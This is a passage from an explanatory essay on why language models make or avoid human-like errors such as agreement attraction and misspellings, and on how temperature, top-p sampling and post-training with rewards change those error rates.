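*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports an experiment in which transformers changed sentences from the past tense to the present. In "My newt near the elephants ran", for example, "ran" should become "runs". In training, the subjects of present-tense sentences never had a phrase like "near the elephants" after them, so "agree with the subject" and "agree with the most recent noun" always gave the same verb. When tested on sentences where the two rules gave different verbs, the transformers did not favour the subject rule. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) had found much the same with older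 networks. The only model in that study that favoured the subject rule was one built around the tree structure of sentences.

A second case comes from COGS, a set of simple English sentences that a computer generates from a grammar. Models translate each sentence into a formula that shows who did what. In training, prepositional phrases follow only objects. The hardest part of the test puts them after subjects, as in "A cat on the mat froze", and a typical error is to report that the mat froze.

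Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, examined these errors on a revised version of the data. Bruns first wrote a solution by hand in a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program needed a special rule to skip nouns that follow a preposition. Without that rule, the program would pick the noun nearest the verb, so Bruns predicted that trained transformers would do the same.

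The transformers got only 19.7% of the sentences right in this part of the test. Bruns analysed errors in sentences with one verb, where the doer came before the verb and exactly one part of the formula was wrong. Of the 767 such errors across ten models, 765 named the wrong doer, and in 740 of those (about 97%) the model had picked the noun nearest the verb. When two prepositional phrases came before the verb, all 22 errors of this kind also fit the predicted pattern.

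No person wrote these sentences, so transformers can produce attraction-like errors without copying human mistakes. But the COGS errors concern meaning, not the number of the verb, and the training data had no subjects with a prepositional phrase. Many of the wrong answers also contained several mistakes at once, which Bruns doesn't explain. The tense experiment does concern verb number, but its training data contained no evidence favoring the right rule. Ordinary text contains millions of sentences that provide such evidence, like "the key to the cabinets is", so neither experiment shows how often a model trained on the web matches the verb to the nearest noun instead of the subject.

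### Comparing models with human readers

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven base models trained on ordinary text, with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters. It compared the models' surprisal, another name for the loss on a single word, with the reading times of people who had seen the same sentences. In theory, people read a word more slowly when its surprisal is higher.

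The first set of sentences had the attractor in a prepositional phrase, as in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". Changing "poster" to "posters" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits on average, making that verb about five times as probable. All eleven models showed this effect, and so do people. For correct sentences the models mostly showed no effect, as in people, but nine of the eleven showed some attraction after plural subjects. The reading study hadn't found this, though two studies of sentence production had.

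An adverb separates the attractor from the verb here, so the word just before the verb can't cause the effect by itself. The models must be using something further back, such as the most recent noun.

The wrong verb remained much less probable than the right one. After "The slogan on the poster", its surprisal was 7.2 bits higher, so the right verb was typically about 150 times as probable. After "The slogan on the posters", the gap was about 5 bits, which makes the right verb roughly 30 times as probable. At that ratio, a model choosing only between the two verbs would typically pick the wrong one about 3% of the time. People in Linzen and Leonard's experiment picked the wrong verb in more than a fifth of cases, though with different sentences.

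The second set used relative clauses, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the attractor, "marines", comes before the true subject, "officer". People show the same pattern here as with prepositional phrases, but none of the eleven models did. Ten of them gave the correct verb a higher probability in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than in the version with "marines", although the mismatched noun should, if anything, have made the correct verb harder to predict. Results also differed between model families.

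Matching the verb to the nearest noun would cause no errors in these clauses, because that noun is the subject. Yet eight of the models gave "want" a higher probability after "The marines who the officer" than after "The marine who the officer". Reliance on nearby words therefore can't explain every attraction effect in trained models, and confusion between nouns in the attention mechanism seems a better explanation here.

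Von der Malsburg and Padó also raise the possibility of copying, though they didn't test it. They note that it could explain why models in the same family behaved alike. Models in a family typically share training text, but they also share a design and a tokenizer, so the similarity is weak evidence for any one cause. Copying might also explain why the models did better on prepositional phrases, if people's errors in that construction are more common in text, but nobody appears to have counted those errors.

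In English, German and Russian, people make more attraction errors when the form of a word is grammatically ambiguous, but in Turkish they don't. Turk and Neu (2026) found in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* that measures taken from language models match the human pattern in English, German and Turkish, and partly in Russian. A model that had copied human errors would show these differences, but a model that confused words because they look identical in text might show them too.

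### Whether human feedback makes the errors more human

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, report that human-like agreement errors appeared in a model trained with human feedback rather than in base models. In training with human feedback, people rank a model's answers and a reward strengthens the ones they prefer. Copied errors would be expected in base models, since they have learned only to predict text.

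They compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback. Each model had to choose between "is" and "are" after openings such as "The dog with the cats". The test had nine conditions: eight combinations of singular and plural nouns with prepositional phrases or relative clauses, and a set of filler sentences. Across these conditions, the correlation between model and human scores was −0.04 for davinci and 0.86 for text-davinci-003, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

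The later model, text-davinci-003, was also worse at the task people find hardest, agreement with a singular subject that has a plural attractor in a prepositional phrase. Its accuracy was 0.28, compared with 0.97 for davinci. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues conclude that human feedback made the errors more human-like. They suggest that davinci's training text already contained agreement errors but the model rarely produced them, and that the people ranking answers may have unconsciously favoured responses with such errors.

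This would be a remarkable result, because it would mean that a model can learn errors from human text but not make them until it is trained with feedback. The evidence for it is weak. The comparison isolates the effect of feedback only if the two models have the same base. The paper says only that feedback is "seemingly" the main difference between them, and gives no evidence that they had the same pretraining. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 more than two years after davinci, so its pretraining may well have been different too.

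The prompt also favours the model trained to follow instructions. The researchers kept it as close as they could to the instructions given to human participants, including the statement that the correct answer was either "is" or "are". An instruction-trained model would treat this as a task, while a base model would treat it as the start of a document, perhaps a grammar quiz, and continue it. Davinci's scores suggest that something like this happened. It did very badly on sentences like "The dogs who ate the cakes", where both nouns are plural and there is no singular noun to attract the verb. A general preference for "is" after this prompt would explain this better than a failure to find the subject.

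The correlations are also imprecise because each is based on only nine conditions. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.97 for text-davinci-003 and from about −0.69 to 0.64 for davinci. Most of the human scores are close together, except for two much lower ones, both for singular subjects with plural attractors. A hypothetical model that failed completely in those two conditions and was perfect in the other seven would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the human scores. One that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would reach about 0.7. A high correlation therefore shows that a model has trouble in roughly the same conditions as people, but not that the cause is the same.

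Correlation also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. The later model, text-davinci-003, had a pattern of errors closer to the human one, but it chose the wrong verb in 72% of cases in this condition, about three times the human rate. People made errors in roughly a quarter of such cases in Linzen and Leonard's experiment. The human scores appear to come from that experiment, which has the same eight conditions and fillers, although the paper credits an earlier one.

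The proposed cause is doubtful as well. People who overlook attraction errors wouldn't penalize them, which would leave the error rate about where it was. To raise it from 3% to 72%, they would have to favour the wrong verb fairly consistently, and davinci would rarely have produced the wrong verb for them to favour.

A fairer experiment would compare a base model with its own post-trained version, using both the bare sentence opening and the instructions. Several developers, including JD.com, have published both versions of a model, so researchers could do this without access to OpenAI's older systems.

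### Why better models resemble people less

If people make attraction errors because of limited memory, models with better memory should make fewer. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that this has happened. Until about 2022, language models that predicted text better also predicted human reading times better. Since then the relationship has reversed, because many words are far more predictable to the newest models than to people.

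Oh and Linzen attribute this to two kinds of memory. First, models have a much larger store of learned material than people. A child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, and models can retain a passage after seeing it a handful of times. Second, transformers keep every word of the current text available, so they can retrieve a noun from thousands of words ago as easily as the last one. People forget, and they confuse nouns that play similar roles in a sentence, which is why, according to Oh and Linzen, transformers make far fewer attraction errors than people.

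When researchers made earlier words harder for a model to use, its predictions generally fitted human reading times better, although one study found that human-like forgetting made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen describe the existing evidence as preliminary and call for experiments that vary the demands on memory directly.

Language models that make fewer grammar errors don't necessarily make more human-like ones. Arehalli and Linzen found that their LSTM language models made more agreement errors than people do. GPT-2 made fewer than the LSTMs, but the pattern of its errors was no closer to that of people. In von der Malsburg and Padó's study, each tenfold increase in model size raised the surprisal of wrong verbs by about 1.4 bits, making them less than half as probable.

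This trend fits the idea that models generate attraction errors through shortcuts and lose them as they improve. It is also consistent with copying, because published text probably contains far fewer attraction errors than people make in a timed experiment, so a better model that matched the text would also make few. But errors from a shortcut could disappear entirely as models improve, while copied errors should level off at the rate in the training text.

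### Separating copied errors from generated ones

Researchers could measure both contributions by changing how often people's errors occur in the training text and leaving everything else alone. They would find the sentences with an attractor, correct any wrong verbs, and train a model on the result. They would then train further models on versions with wrong verbs planted at known rates. If r is the share of these sentences with the wrong verb, and e is the probability the trained model gives to the wrong verb in new sentences, the results might roughly follow a straight line:

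e = a + b × r

Here a is the error rate when there are no errors to copy, so it measures the errors that the model produces on its own. The slope b measures copying. A model that matched its training text perfectly would have a = 0 and b = 1.

Suppose the models gave the wrong verb a probability of 3% with no planted errors, 7.5% with errors planted in 5% of the sentences, and 12% with errors planted in 10%. Then a would be 3% and b would be 0.9. If real text had the wrong verb in 1% of such sentences, copying would add 0.9 percentage points to the 3% the model would produce anyway. Repeating the experiment at several stages of training would check this, since a should shrink as the model learns the rule, while b should not.

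Comparing models trained on different texts isn't enough to show whether they copied their errors from people. Arehalli and Linzen found that the errors of their LSTM models changed with both the size and the genre of the training text. But Wikipedia and news articles differ in their correct sentences as well as their mistakes, and either difference could affect a model's errors.

Removing whole constructions has a similar problem. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that deletes every sentence in which a prepositional phrase follows the subject, while keeping such phrases after objects. This removes any human attraction errors in the construction, but it also removes the correct sentences that teach a model to ignore the attractor. Any change in the model's error rate would therefore mix the two effects.

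A less demanding method would be to estimate which training sentences push a model towards the wrong verb. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues instead looked for sentences that help a model choose the grammatical option. They trained small transformers on Wikipedia and used a mathematical approximation to estimate how much each training sentence contributed to 15 grammatical abilities, including agreement across a distracting noun. For each ability, they excluded sentences containing the construction itself and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text.

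To check the estimates, they retrained the models without those sentences. For every ability and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed a similar set of random sentences, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Before they set any sentences aside, examples of the construction itself made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any ability, and under 19% for all but one.

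A model therefore learns "the key to the cabinets is" largely from sentences that look quite different. Researchers could use the same method to rank sentences by how strongly they favour "are" in that position, then read the top few hundred. If copying were the main cause, many of them should contain human agreement errors. If the model were matching the verb to the nearest noun, most would be correct sentences such as "The cabinets are locked".

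## How the choice of words from the predictions removes or keeps errors

The software that runs a language model often favours probable tokens or excludes improbable ones, rather than drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can remove most misspellings from the text.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities just before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides the results by their total so that they add up to one again:

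q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all tokens y. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At lower temperatures, small probabilities shrink relative to large ones, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

In the example with three spellings, "definitely" has a probability of 90%, "definately" 8% and "definitly" 2%. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.8168, so the probability of "definitely" rises to 0.81 / 0.8168, or 99.2%.

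| Temperature | definitely | definately | definitly | Both errors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.78% | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 78.2% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 21.8% |

At T = 0.2, the model would misspell the word about once in 180,000 attempts.

Temperature affects scattered typing slips more than a misspelling that many people share. Suppose people get a word wrong 1% of the time. If they all use the same wrong spelling, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the error rate to about one in 10,000. If their errors are spread evenly over 160 different slips, the rate falls to about one in 1.6 million, because each slip starts with a much smaller probability. Temperatures above 1 raise both error rates. At T = 1.5, the shared misspelling rises from 1% to about 4.5%, and the slips together rise from 1% to about 20%.

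When a misspelling takes several tokens, the software applies the temperature to each one. In the earlier example, " Mississippi" was 100 times as probable as " Mis", the fragment that begins "Misissippi". At T = 0.5, that ratio rises to 10,000. The misspelling can't occur more often than its first fragment, so its rate drops from one per 350 correct spellings to less than one per 10,000. A low temperature probably does less to prevent errors like GPT-2's "oceansic", where the first token may have been a likely choice.

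### Cutting off improbable tokens

Another common method, top-p sampling, discards improbable tokens. The software adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches a chosen cutoff, p. It then drops the remaining tokens and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. With a cutoff of 0.8, it keeps only "definitely", whose 90% already exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.95, it also keeps "definately" to reach the total. It drops "definitly", and the probability of "definately" rises from 8% to 8.2%. A cutoff therefore either removes a misspelling or makes it a little more common.

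Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 40 most probable. If only the three spellings of "definitely" were possible, top-40 sampling would keep them all.

Many words besides "definitely" and "definately" would usually fit, and this matters more for top-p than for temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the ratio of "definitely" to "definately" from about 11:1 to about 127:1, regardless of the other words. A top-p cutoff of 0.8 removes the misspelling if the tokens ranked above it have a combined probability of 80% or more, and keeps it otherwise. Whether top-p removes a given misspelling can therefore vary from sentence to sentence.

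### Why a model can spell better than its sources

Imitation limits how good a model can be when its words are chosen without temperature or a cutoff. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model can do better than every person whose work it learned from.

Here, an expert is anyone whose answers the model is trained on, however good or bad they are. Each question goes to one expert, and every expert is equally likely to receive it. A model that minimizes its cross-entropy on the answers reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. If three people spell 95%, 90% and 85% of words correctly, a model that reproduces their average probabilities is expected to spell 90% correctly.

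Zhang and colleagues note that, without the assumption that everyone is equally likely to answer, exact imitation might beat the best expert. That assumption often fails for ordinary writing, because people write more about subjects they know. If eye doctors write most of the sentences containing "ophthalmologist" and lawyers most of those containing "subpoena", a model that matches the text could spell both words better than either group would.

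Lowering the temperature removes the limit in another way, by acting as a majority vote among the experts. Suppose three people each know how to spell a different third of a list of hard words, and guess at random among ten plausible spellings for the rest. For any word, one person is always right and the other two are right one time in ten. In their combined text, the correct spelling makes up 40% of the spellings of each word, and each of the nine wrong ones makes up 6.7%. Each person is right 40% of the time over the whole list, and so is a model that imitates them exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, the model is right 80% of the time, and at very low temperatures it is almost always right.

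Zhang and colleagues prove that when different people know different things and guess at random elsewhere, drawing answers at some low temperature beats every expert. They prove the same for a single expert who makes random mistakes. More generally, if always choosing the most probable answer beats every expert, so does drawing answers at any sufficiently low temperature. Their temperature formula differs slightly from the usual one, but both leave only the most probable answer as the temperature approaches zero.

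Researchers tested this with chess by training small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw the board or the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model through 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed the level of the players it learned from.

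Low temperature helped mainly by preventing occasional blunders. In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Typing errors by a person who knows the spelling are similar, because that person still types the correct form most often.

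Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because players rated up to 1500 vary less in their choice of moves, which leaves fewer scattered errors to remove. The average variety of moves in their data did fall as the rating limit rose, but they could measure it only in positions that occurred often, which excludes most of the middle of a game. A limit on how well such a small model can play would also explain why none of the three went far beyond 1500.

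### Mistakes that most people share

A majority vote works only when people's mistakes differ. In the example of the three people with the list of hard words, if the two who don't know a word both spell it by sound and arrive at the same wrong form, that form makes up two-thirds of the spellings of that word in the text. A model that matches the text then gets the word wrong 67% of the time, and 80% of the time at T = 0.5.

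Even common misspellings are usually in the minority. "Millenium" made up nearly a fifth of the web hits for that word in the 2006 counts, and a model that matched those counts would write it about 5% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Reinterpreted phrases such as "free reign" come much closer to half. Oxford University Press' *Shifting Idioms* (2007) gives the share of each form in the Oxford English Corpus, a large collection of 21st-century texts. The last column of the table shows how often a model that matched the corpus would write the newer form at T = 0.5.

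| Original form | Newer form | Newer form's share in the corpus | Its share at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleight of hand | slight of hand | 15% | 3% |
| home in on | hone in on | 35% | 22% |
| free rein | free reign | 46% | 42% |
| vocal cords | vocal chords | 49% | 48% |
| just deserts | just desserts | 58% | 66% |
| strait-laced | straight-laced | 66% | 79% |

With greedy decoding, the model would always write the original form of the first four phrases and the newer form of the last two.

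When the two forms are nearly equally common, even a fairly low temperature changes little. Suppose 55% of people write the wrong form and 45% the right one. A model that matches these frequencies is wrong 55% of the time at T = 1, 60% at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 0.2 and 88% at T = 0.1. A top-p cutoff of 0.8 keeps both forms and leaves the error rate at 55%, while a cutoff of 0.5 removes the correct form. Raising the temperature to 1.5 helps slightly by bringing the two probabilities closer together, but it would cause many more errors on other words.

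Which spelling is more common can also depend on the kind of text. Language Log's *Rein and reign* (2022) reports that a collection of online news contained 7,136 instances of "free rein" and 3,738 of the error "free reign". In a collection from less formal websites, "free reign" was more common, by 5,043 to 3,264. A model that matched the frequencies in the news collection would write "free reign" 34% of the time at T = 1 and 22% at T = 0.5. For the informal collection, the same change in temperature would raise the figure from 61% to 70%. A model trained on both kinds of text would presumably use the context to tell them apart, so the same low temperature could make the error less frequent in a news report and more frequent in a forum post.

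Context can have this effect even on an ordinary misspelling. In the earlier example of people who always misspell "definitely", someone who has used "definately" once uses it again 80% of the time and writes "definitly" otherwise. At T = 0.5 the model writes "definately" 94% of the time, because a temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most likely word in that context.

A mistake that most people make may also become accepted. Oxford's dictionaries already listed "straight-laced" as an acceptable alternative in 2007, but not "slight of hand". Passing 50% doesn't automatically make a form acceptable. Oxford University Press (2007) explains in a later column that its editors use the figures to help decide which variants to include and how to present them. Merriam-Webster calls the confusion behind "free reign" understandable but still treats the phrase as wrong. An idealised writer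 who follows a dictionary and a model that follows the majority will therefore agree on most phrases and differ on a few, and some of those differences may disappear as dictionaries change.

### Counting errors in generated text

McCoy and colleagues counted typos in text from the largest GPT-2 model. They gave it openings from web pages like those it was trained on and had it generate 1,100 more tokens for each. At every step the software drew from the 40 most probable tokens, the setting GPT-2's developers had used. The researchers compared the results with human text from the same source. One of them, who was trained in linguistics, then sorted by hand all the words that had never occurred in GPT-2's training text.

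GPT-2's new words included 754 typos. Of these, 706 had incorrect spacing or punctuation, and some of those errors came from the program that the researchers used to split the text into words. The other 48 were misspellings. The samples appear to total about 4 million words, so there was roughly one such misspelling for every 80,000 words.

GPT-2's text had far fewer typos than the human text. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-2 writes in tokens instead of letters, but top-40 sampling, which picks only from the 40 most probable tokens, could have a similar effect. The first token of an unusual typo will seldom be among those 40, so the software would discard it even if GPT-2 gave it the right probability. The researchers tried other sampling methods when they studied the originality of GPT-2's text, but they report the typo count only for top-40 sampling, so we can't use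 that count to distinguish between the two explanations.

The count also leaves out every misspelling that occurred in the 7.7 billion words of training text, so GPT-2 could have written "definately" hundreds of times without adding to the 48. The errors McCoy and colleagues did count are mostly scattered slips, which any method that favours probable tokens should remove first. The result therefore gives little information about how often GPT-2 repeats common misspellings.

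By contrast, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) found in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* that people's paragraphs contained fewer errors of grammar and usage than GPT-3's. They gave several models the first sentence of a news article and had each write a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p cutoff of 0.96, which removes relatively little. Ten paid annotators read each paragraph and marked its problems without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

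The effect of model size was unclear. Between GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, the share of text that annotators marked for grammar and usage levelled off, but the number of separate errors continued to fall. Each annotator marked about one such error for every four GPT-3 paragraphs. Annotators often disagreed. Only 30% of the words that at least one annotator marked for grammar or usage were also marked by another, even after the researchers excluded the mildest errors.

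These errors differ from the typos that McCoy and colleagues counted. Dou and colleagues' category covers missing, extra, wrong and misplaced words, but not spelling. In one of their examples, a researcher explains "the positive emoticons in cats", where the word should probably be "emotions". News articles also go through editing, unlike much of the web text that McCoy and colleagues used for comparison. A model could quite possibly make fewer typos than people who write web pages and more wrong word choices than journalists.

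Sampling settings had a large effect on the total number of errors, which included grammar errors, contradictions, repetition and false statements. With greedy decoding, GPT-3's text had more errors than that of a GPT-2 model less than a hundredth of its size. Adding a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the token appears, reduced the errors to about the human level. Since this penalty discourages repetition, the main problem with greedy decoding was probably repetition. Greedy decoding can therefore almost eliminate misspellings and still produce poor text.

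In principle, a frequency penalty could also cause misspellings. The full penalty that Dou and colleagues used divides a token's odds by about 2.7 for each earlier use. If "definitely" starts out 11 times as probable as "definately", one use reduces that to about 4 times. After three uses the misspelling would be more probable, because the penalty has not yet applied to its fragments. In practice the model would more likely switch to "certainly", and the earlier correct spellings would also make a misspelling less likely.

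Neither study compares a base model's misspelling rate at T = 1 with the rate in its training text. Researchers could do this with an open model such as Olmo 3 by sampling text without a cutoff, then using the same method to count misspellings in that text and in a sample of the training data. If the model matched the general websites that Flachs and colleagues examined, a million words of its output would contain about 380 misspellings, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Counting common misspellings and unusual slips separately would show whether GPT-2 made few typos because it writes in tokens or because of the top-40 cutoff.

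### What happens in long passages

Drawing every token in proportion to its probability also has a drawback, which grows with the length of the text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured it in base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's loss on human text with the entropy of its output, which is its average loss on text it generates itself. The two would be equal if the model matched human writing exactly.

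The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the passages went on, but the entropy of their own text kept rising and ended well above that loss. Earlier research had linked this rise to more errors and less coherence.

Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a simplified model of learning. Any large body of text contains many items that occur only once, and a model has to give such items some probability. When it happens to draw one, it has to continue from a context it knows little about, and its next predictions become less certain. The chance of drawing an item that occurred only once in m training examples falls roughly in proportion to

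m^(1/α − 1)

α describes how quickly frequency falls from common items to rare ones. For ordinary prose it is close to 1, which makes the exponent close to zero. At the value measured for the short stories, 1.114, a thousand times as much training text would only halve the chance. For code, where α is about 1.5, the same increase would cut it to a tenth. The experiments roughly agreed with this, as larger models had a clearly smaller gap on code but hardly any improvement on prose. However, three datasets are too few to establish the connection firmly.

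Unusual misspellings such as "definitrly" are the kind of rare item this explanation describes. But the study measured entropy rather than spelling, and a story can become incoherent while every word is spelled correctly. The results do suggest that real models at T = 1 behave differently from the ideal model in the example with careful and careless writers. That model's average error rate stayed the same from the first word to the last.

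Sampling at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the entropy, and larger models needed about the same reduction in temperature as smaller ones. Developers therefore have a reason to sample below a temperature of 1 even if they don't care about spelling, and doing so also reduces misspellings.

In theory, applying the temperature to whole passages instead of single tokens could correct the entropy without increasing the loss on human text. But this would require adding up the probabilities of every possible passage, and there are far too many to compute. Cao and colleagues prove that a faster procedure exists if another model can predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible next token. They describe this procedure as impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token at every position.

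The methods used in practice all make the model a worse predictor of human text. In the example with three spellings, the entropy and the loss are both 0.54 bits at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.07 bits but raises the loss to 0.79 bits, because people write "definately" 8% of the time and its adjusted probability is less than 1%.

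## What training after pretraining does to errors

Pretraining teaches a base model to write "definately" about as often as people do, yet assistants rarely misspell anything. Sampling at a low temperature accounts for some of the difference. Post-training also changes the model's probabilities, usually by training it first on example answers and then with rewards.

### From matching text to earning rewards

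Training on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model still does best by matching the frequencies in its training text. But developers choose the answers and try to keep mistakes out of them, so this text comes much closer to the idealised writer's. If the examples contain the word "definitely" 1,000 times and one of those is misspelled, the loss is lowest when the model gives misspellings a probability of 0.1%, not 10%.

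The examples also share a layout, in which a reply follows a user's message. Nearly every reply is free of errors, so a model can lower its loss by learning to treat the start of a reply as strong evidence of a careful writer, without changing its predictions for forum posts. This is probably easier than unlearning thousands of misspellings one by one.

When a model is trained with rewards, it writes several answers to a request, and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be a person, a second model trained to predict people's preferences, or a program that checks the result. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. Because the model no longer has to match existing text, if "definately" lowers an answer's score even slightly, training will on average make that misspelling less likely.

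Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In a common version, training maximizes

E_q[r(x)] − β D(q ‖ p)

Here p is the starting model, q is the new one, and r(x) is the reward for writing x. The first term is the average reward for what the new model writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best q, the quantity r(x) − β ln[q(x)/p(x)] is the same for every x. If it weren't, moving a little probability to an x with a higher value would improve the total. It follows that

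q(x) = p(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Σ p(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose a model gives the correct spelling of "definitely" a probability of 90% and two misspellings 8% and 2%. Training gives the correct spelling a reward of 1 and the misspellings 0, with a penalty weight β of 0.2. This multiplies the odds of the correct spelling by e⁵, or about 148, so the model misspells the word about once in 1,300 attempts instead of once in ten. The penalty does little to prevent this because, in the direction it uses, the divergence is only 0.15 bits even for a model that never misspells the word.

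In this formula, "definately" remains four times as probable as "definitly" because both receive the same reward. Training makes errors rare but doesn't change the model's information about which errors people make.

Rewards can also correct a mistake that most people make, whereas a low temperature makes it more frequent. In the Oxford corpus, 58% of writers used "just desserts" for "just deserts". With the same reward and β, that share would fall to 0.9%. The scorer would have to recognize the mistake, though. A scorer who makes it too would leave the frequencies unchanged or make the mistake more common.

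Real scorers judge whole answers, so one wrong letter may hardly change the score. If the correct spelling earned only 0.1 more than the misspellings, the error rate would fall from 10% to 6.3%. Direct penalties for misspelling therefore probably reduce errors less than the clean examples do. Scorers' general preference for answers that sound knowledgeable may also help, since knowledgeable writers make fewer mistakes.

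### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

A model that has stopped matching human frequencies should be less well calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability it gave each option with how often that option was right. The probabilities were close to the actual frequencies before reinforcement learning and further off afterwards (results reprinted by Kalai and colleagues).

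These results concern exam answers. A similar test for spelling would use passages written by people and compare the probability the model assigns to each misspelling with how often that misspelling actually comes next. An assistant should do worse on this test than its base model, though few users would object.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human preferences makes a model converge on a single highly rated response, and that each stage of post-training narrows its output further. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, one version of Llama 2 puts over 60% of its probability on "5". A Mistral assistant picks the name "Avery" 40 times as often as it occurs in the US population. According to Hu and colleagues, no major release since GPT-4 has included a calibration evaluation, so nobody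 outside the companies can say how far the 2023 result holds for current assistants.

Hu and colleagues consider it a failure when a model leaves out valid responses. Most people wouldn't call "definately" a valid response, so correct spelling isn't a failure by this standard. But the same training can narrow the range of language that isn't an error. If a user asks GPT-4o for a story with a Black protagonist, for example, it tends to scatter "finna" and "chile" through the text, which reduces a wide range of speech to a caricature. Assistants have a related difficulty when imitating bad spelling, because a few conspicuous errors are easier to produce than a realistic mixture.

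### Comparing base models, assistants and people

No published study appears to have counted misspellings in the output of both a base model and the assistant trained from it. The available studies either compare assistants with people or measure something other than spelling.

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of invented words such as "sottle" and "bocket". The people were native speakers of English, Spanish, Catalan or Greek, 40 for each language, and each language had 30 words. Five of the models were chat assistants, and the sixth, BERT, failed almost completely.

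In English, people gave the expected plural 84.8% of the time, and the Mistral assistant always did. Some people made typos, such as "macumber" for "mucumbers", or replaced an invented word with a real one, such as "fomputer" with "computer". The models made neither kind of error in English. But people and the models both gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", evidently by analogy with "fungi", and in Catalan both wrote "fronjes" where the spelling rules require "fronges".

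The absence of typos is weaker evidence than it seems. If each assistant answered each question once, the assistants gave only 150 English answers, compared with up to 1,200 from people. Even if assistants made typos in 1% of their answers, there would be a 22% chance of finding none in 150.

The paper also reports no typos from models in Greek, but its examples include two misspelled Greek answers from models. One has a single letter where the invented word has a double letter, and the other uses the wrong one of the two Greek letters for "o". Greek speakers normally pronounce the right and wrong spellings the same way, so these look more like sound-based misspellings than typing slips. Such errors may have appeared in Greek because Greek text is much scarcer online than English.

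*Who Wrote This?* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to mark grammar errors in news articles and short stories of at least 300 words. Texts by people typically needed 10 to 30 corrections, while texts by four assistants, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, needed 0 to 10, and often close to none.

GPT-4o may have exaggerated the gap. At the rate Flachs and colleagues found on general websites, a 300-word text has about six errors. Unless the texts were much longer than the minimum, GPT-4o was probably also correcting choices of style. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that models tend to rewrite sentences written by people and leave those written by models unchanged.

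Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions show mixed effects on grammar. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were better at using "an" where needed. The post-trained versions were much better at choosing "is" over "are", but that task involved arithmetic, which post-training emphasizes. By contrast, the earlier text-davinci-003 made more agreement errors than davinci, though the two may not have shared a base.

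Base models seem closer to people in style than post-trained models do. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared texts on several dimensions of style and found that the Llama 3.1 base model matched human writing best overall. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did very well. The paper notes that davinci-002 was also the last of its models to train without text from earlier language models, so post-training may not be the only reason for the difference.

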